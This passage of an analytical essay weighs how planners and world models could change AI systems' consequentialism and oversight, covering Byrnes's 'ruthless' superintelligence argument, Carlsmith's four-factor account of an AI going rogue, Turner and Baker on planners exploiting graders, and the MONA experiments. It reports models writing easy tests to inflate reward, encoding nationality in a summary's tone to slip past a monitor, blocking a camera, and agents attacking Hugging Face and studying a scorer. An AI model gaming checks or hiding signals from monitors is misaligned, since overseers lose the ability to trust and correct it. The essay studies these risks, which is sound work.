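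If language models were absorbing planners, they would get better results with the same harness and the same amount of written reasoning. More developers would also report training their models to predict observations, as the Qwen team has. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found forecasts inside a frontier model, edited them and saw the model's actions change to match, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent.

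In July 2026, Schema seemed to show that a language model needed an outside program to organise its model of a game, but two months later Astra did about as well without one. It would be much better evidence that planners will join language models if a separate planner still improved the best language model two or three generations later.

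## How a shift would change the consequentialism of frontier systems

Even if language models absorb planners and the products still look like today's, the new systems could choose their actions very differently. The four questions give a rough comparison of how consequentialist the seven cases are.

| Case | Where it predicts results | What scores them | Options compared | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
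| MuZero | Separate model, before each move | Learned reward and value, based on the game's score | 800 simulations per move in board games, 50 in Atari | The end of a board game |
| Dreamer | Separate model, during training only | Learned reward and value, based on events in the game | None when it acts | 16 steps, extended to about a minute by the critic |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Separate model, before each action | Distance from a goal picture | About 8,000 movements | One step |
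| AlphaProof | In Lean, which carries out each tactic | Lean, with a learned estimate of the steps left | Up to thousands of simulations | The end of the proof |
| Reasoning models | Inside the language model | Their own judgement, shaped by training rewards | No fixed number | From a line of verse to a task lasting days |
| Agents trained on prediction | Usually inside the language model | Training rewards or an estimated chance of success | Usually one plan | From one response to a summary of the whole task |
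| Scientist AI | Separate predictor, before an action goes ahead | A limit on harm that people set | One action against doing nothing | As far as the question asks |

The systems with the most thorough search have the narrowest aims. V-JEPA 2-AC compares thousands of possible movements, but only by how closely it predicts the next moment will match an image of the goal. A reasoning model may weigh just a few options, but it can do so in almost any field and pursue one aim for days. A system that combined such thorough search with a reasoning model's breadth and persistence would be more consequentialist than any system in the table.

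The three main views are that a shift could make frontier systems far more consequentialist, that it could matter less than how developers train them, and that it could make them easier to control because a planner has separate parts.

### Byrnes's argument that capable planners are ruthless

Steven Byrnes holds the first view. His 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), such as an AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences without help. He expects ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether people live or die. His argument has four steps.

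1. A system that acted at random would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The system imitates skilled people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.
3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will depend on search.
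4. Search is ruthless by default. An objective of making people happy could lead to something like the heroin plan, and a planner penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes expects the danger to come first from a new kind of AI, which would be displacement. But he thinks the danger would be the same if someone gave language models the full power of search, which would be absorption. He considers the language models of early 2026 basically safe because he thinks nearly all their abilities come from imitation. He wrote this about five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

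### What his readers disputed

Readers questioned whether imitation explains so much. Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, who found that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. One reader replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so such results may soon be out of date. In the experiments on synthetic problems, reinforcement learning did extend what the models could solve, which partly supports this reader.

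Asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that might at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning and still got a well-behaved model. He would probably be confused if a model behaved well after its reasoning no longer resembled any human language. He might be confused if trained models gave answers that had odds of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under their base models, however cleverly researchers sampled from those base models.

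His third step rests on a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity started from a similar position and invented science and industry. Byrnes thinks the models would fail to do the same, because they would need some test for which new ideas to add to their weights. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. They could instead keep whatever worked, but then they would be learning from results, and the influence of human text would fade almost to nothing over the centuries.

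One reader asked whether good notes could replace changes to the weights. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which capable adults who have never seen linear algebra take turns trying to invent it. Each gets an hour to read the notes and add to them. He thinks they would never succeed, because it takes more than an hour to learn the existing concepts well enough to extend them.

Another reader thought a model could learn from results and keep its good character if developers continued to train that character throughout. As a simplified calculation, suppose pretraining counts as one unit of training and each year of learning from results adds another. Pretraining's share falls to 10% after nine years and 1% after 99. If a tenth of every new unit is character training, the share that teaches good behaviour never falls below 10%. No one knows whether that would be enough. Someone also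 has to score the character training, and a system that has become good at raising its score could learn to look good to the scorer.

Several readers pointed out that people also pursue outcomes, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes again attributes this to social instincts, for which engineers have not yet found an equivalent.

One of these readers thought no special instinct was needed. The reader argued that evolution rewarded people for seeming to be good allies, and that honest commitment was easier to maintain than constant pretence. Developers could apply similar pressure by inspecting their models and testing them often. Byrnes replied that pretence is easy for anyone who isn't troubled by it, just as people can discuss a television character and then the actor without confusing the two. He added that if an inspection revealed scheming, retraining from scratch would produce the same scheming,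 and training against the inspection would teach the model to hide it.

Byrnes makes a good case that search doesn't become considerate by itself, and the server example supports him. His division between imitation and search is less convincing for current systems, which combine the two. Frontier models could stay somewhere between imitation and ruthless search for years, and we can't tell from his argument how dangerous they would be.

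### How human-like safe motivations must be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a system can pursue outcomes and still be safe, even if its motives are rather alien. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that AI systems will acquire strange goals and pursue them at our expense. He accepts that an AI that optimised the future as hard as it could would need exactly the right values. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which leaves more room for error.

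A motive such as honesty can enter a decision as a goal or as a rule. A planner whose goal is to minimise lying might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. An agent with a rule against lying checks only whether the action it is considering is a lie, and refuses if it is.

Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in a photograph, as opposed to designing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat will still get most photographs right. A search for the most cat-like image is more likely to end up where that concept departs from ours. A rule that an AI uses to reject actions is more like the classifier, so it can differ somewhat from human honesty as long as it gives the right answer in the situations the AI actually meets.

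He describes an AI's incentive to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking power, in terms of four quantities. Ambition (A) is how much it wants what it would gain. Failure aversion (F) is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Inhibition (I) is its reluctance to use the necessary methods, and satisfaction (S) is how content it is with its best permitted option. Carlsmith gives no formula, but we can combine them by supposing that the AI goes rogue if

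pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

where p is its chance of success. Let A be 100, F 20, I 5 and S 10. With a 10% chance of success, the left side is 10 − 18 − 5 = −13, so the AI keeps to the permitted option. With a 50% chance it is 50 − 10 − 5 = 35, and the AI goes rogue. To prevent that, its developers would have to raise its inhibition above 30 or find a way to lower its chance of success. Carlsmith therefore wants limits on what an AI *can* do as well as better motives.

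He concedes that rules can fail. An AI with a rule against lying may find a way to gain power without lying, and an AI will break a rule that has too little weight if it stands to gain enough. He also expects some commercial AI to pursue goals over years, because customers will want it to, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives. Still, he plausibly explains how a system could be good at reaching outcomes without being ruthless, while Byrnes's fourth step suggests that such a system is unlikely.

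Frontier systems would become much more consequentialist if planners displaced language models, because the planners might have no human habits to start from. Dreamer 4 is a partial exception, since it first learns by imitation and is then penalized for moving far from the imitated behavior. If planners were added to language models, the effect would depend largely on what the planners chose. A planner that chooses how to grip a plate has little effect on what a household robot is trying to do, but one that chooses among a language model's proposals for running a company has a large effect on what that system is trying to do. If language models absorbed planning, the increase would depend on how they were trained. Learning to predict web pages gives a model foresight, and rewarding it for distant results trains it to use that foresight.

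### What a general agent must know

If so much depends on training, the presence of a separate planner may be a poor guide to how a system behaves. A theorem supports part of this view. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design. They make these assumptions:

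- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the odds of moving between them don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. A repair robot might have to fix a machine step by step or else find an engineer.
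- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a robot's button works with some unknown probability. We ask the robot to make the button work either at most 60 times in 100 presses or more than 60 times, whichever it prefers. A competent robot will choose the more likely result. We can estimate how often the button works, even if the robot can't tell us, by moving the threshold until its choice changes.

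A few values show what the bound requires.

| Sub-goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | True probability (P) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10% | 50% | 10.5 percentage points |
| 501 | 10% | 50% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 501 | 90% | 50% | 10.0 percentage points |
| 51 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.7 percentage points |

Even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have an accurate model. The third agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but its model must be about as accurate as that of the first, which does much better on tasks a tenth as long. For rare events, though, even a quite competent agent's model can be badly wrong. In the last row, the possible error is nearly seven times the probability of a disk failure, so the model could leave out disk failures entirely.

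The bound gives no information when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues treated short-sighted agents separately. They proved that an agent's choices can be perfect for goals that depend only on the next state and still reveal nothing about the probabilities, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' choices. The model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

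The theorem weakens the distinction between systems with a world model and systems without one. A general-purpose language model agent that could meet the theorem's conditions would contain a world model as surely as MuZero does. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses that model to look ahead, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, a policy could learn from a planner and then act without looking ahead, as Dreamer does, and an observer could still recover a world model from its choices.

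The theorem also has no bearing on what an agent would pursue if no one gave it a goal, because it covers only agents that are good at achieving goals they are given. A planner that protects the backups, a planner that deletes them, and a Scientist AI that only estimates the chance of losing them could all use the same accurate model of the server.

Training probably does more than architecture to determine which outcomes a system pursues, but architecture still affects how directly it pursues them. A planner that replaced language models would apply its objective to every choice, including choices nobody had trained it for. If a planner were combined with a language model, developers would have to check both the training of the model that proposed actions and the score used to select among them. If language models absorbed planning, the architecture might not change. The same network could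 imitate people, carry out a user's request or optimize a score, depending on what its developers had rewarded.

### Objectives and the search for errors

Advocates of explicit planners see an advantage in keeping the objective, the horizon and the list of options as separate parts, because an engineer could change each one without retraining the system. The engineer could add a penalty (as LeCun proposes), shorten the planner's horizon or forbid a type of action. Byrnes's criticism of LeCun was that nobody knows what objective to write. Another problem is how a planner treats any objective that comes from a separate evaluator.

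*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, describes a problem with designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part aims for the highest grade. Since every grader makes mistakes, the first part has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates.

They illustrate this with a mother who can decide what her son will care about. She could make him value hard work, or value doing whatever *she* would judge to be hard work. At first, both versions study. Later, the second version notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans more highly if they involve spending time near the teacher, so he starts to neglect his studies and hang around the gym. If he became much smarter, he could find far stranger plans that she would rate higher still.

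The best-of-n experiments measured a mild form of this problem, in which a wider search eventually chose worse answers. Turner and Baker think the problem would be far worse for a superintelligent planner that could consider almost any course of action, even if its goal were as simple as planting flowers. A better grader wouldn't be enough, because it would have to withstand every plan the planner could invent.

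They don't object to all planning. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing is unlikely to have searched for flaws in their own judgement. The danger grows as a system considers more plans of more kinds, and as it aims more completely at the grade itself.

One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers of capable planners would have to solve part of this problem anyway. A planner that exploits errors in its own world model makes plans that fail in the real world. Developers will therefore need methods that steer it away from plans that look good only because of a doubtful prediction, and those methods might also protect its goals. This seems right for errors in the world model, which can be discovered when plans fail, but it doesn't help with errors in the objective. A planner that deletes backups to free up space gets exactly the space it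 predicted, so methods that check for doubtful predictions would not rule out the plan.

The discussion of Turner and Baker's essay also raised the question of whether the same difficulty arises when an agent learns to plan internally. Such an agent might avoid a built-in contest between a proposer and a grader. But a language model can still learn during training to pursue a high grade, and the Hugging Face agents spent days studying how their test's scorer worked.

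### Limiting how far a system looks ahead

A planner's horizon seems like the easiest part to control, and an experiment with language models suggests that limiting it could help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method designed to stop AI from learning harmful plans that unfold over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward later, as well as now. It maximises

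r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount. Their method, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only with

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer, and it gains nothing from setting up a trick to get more reward later.

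The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so that a poor program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

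In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on that summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone instead. It wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher's finances, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had an extremely low margin. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

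The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. The researchers computed the agent's policy with a planning algorithm whose horizon they could set. The agent pushed in one box as intended when the horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough. When the researchers made the overseer's opinions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it could still do the task without learning to block the camera.

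The method would make it hard or impossible to learn a strategy that no overseer would have recognised as good, such as AlphaGo's surprising 37th move against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes did limited damage. The method also can't prevent one-step tricks, such as flattering a user, or bad behaviour learned elsewhere in training.

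The most important limitation is that the approval has to depend on whether an action looks wise beforehand, not on how it turns out. In one version of the experiment, the researchers scored each loan summary by showing it to a second, fixed model and checking whether that model made the right decision. Hidden signals of nationality returned, because the first model learned to influence the second through the tone of its summaries.

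This limits what an engineer can achieve by shortening a planner's rollouts. MuZero would still choose chess moves that help it win the game even if it looked only one move ahead, because its value function learned from finished games. A value function trained on results is, in effect, a form of approval that depends on outcomes. To make such a planner short-sighted, engineers would have to retrain or remove its value function, so the planning horizon is less separate from the rest of the system than it seems.

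The two Gemini experiments are also the best evidence that training matters more than architecture. The models had the same design and rewards, and neither had a separate planner. They differed only in how training passed reward back to earlier steps, and that difference determined whether they learned to cheat.

### Readable and latent plans

People can oversee a planner more easily if they can read its plans. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader proposed keeping an AI's world model separate from its policy. Developers could then simulate the policy's future inside the world model and discard the policy if the simulation ended in disaster.

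Byrnes replied that the model might have 10 million unlabelled concepts with a billion connections between them, and a plan would be a list of a few thousand of their reference numbers. Nobody could tell from the list whether the plan would kill anyone. He also estimated that a person consults and revises their picture of the world about five times a second. At that rate, an AI would produce 18,000 plans or revisions an hour, and a company that stopped to examine each one would lose to a competitor that didn't.

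Reasoning in text avoids some of these difficulties. A monitor can read a plan before the system carries it out, and investigators can search the record after an accident, as METR's did after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators can also get ideas for tests by following up an odd sentence in a plan, whereas a classifier that reads latent states detects only what its designers thought to look for.

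Readable text can be misleading, as the loan experiment shows. The monitor saw everything the model wrote and almost never raised an alarm. The researchers confirmed that nationality affected the model's decisions by changing it on otherwise identical applications. That kind of test would work equally well on a system that planned in latent states. Richens and colleagues' method could in principle help too, since it recovers a world model from an agent's choices without examining the agent's internals, but they have shown this only in a very small environment.

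If frontier systems planned in latent states instead of text, overseers would still have some useful tools, but they would lose the easiest one, which is reading the system's reasoning. They would have to decide in advance what to test, and they would find it much harder to stop a bad plan before the system acted on it.

If a planner replaced language models, engineers could inspect and edit its objective. However, its plans would probably be in latent states, which people can't read directly, and its search would constantly favor plans that exploit any flaws in the objective. A JEPA-type system would need better decoders to make its plans readable.

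Adding world models and planners to language models could preserve the most control. WebDreamer writes its predictions in ordinary sentences, and a robot could receive its subgoals in words even if a latent planner controlled each movement. The planning that people couldn't read would then cover only a second or so at a time. An overseer could also use a separate score to reject dangerous actions without training the language model to satisfy that score, much as Bengio proposes for the Scientist AI's guardrail.

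Under absorption, there would be no separate objective to edit, so people would depend more on what the model writes. A reasoning model that continued to plan mostly in text would leave a useful but imperfect record of its planning. One that moved its planning into latent states would be the hardest of these systems to govern, because it would have neither a separate objective nor a readable plan.
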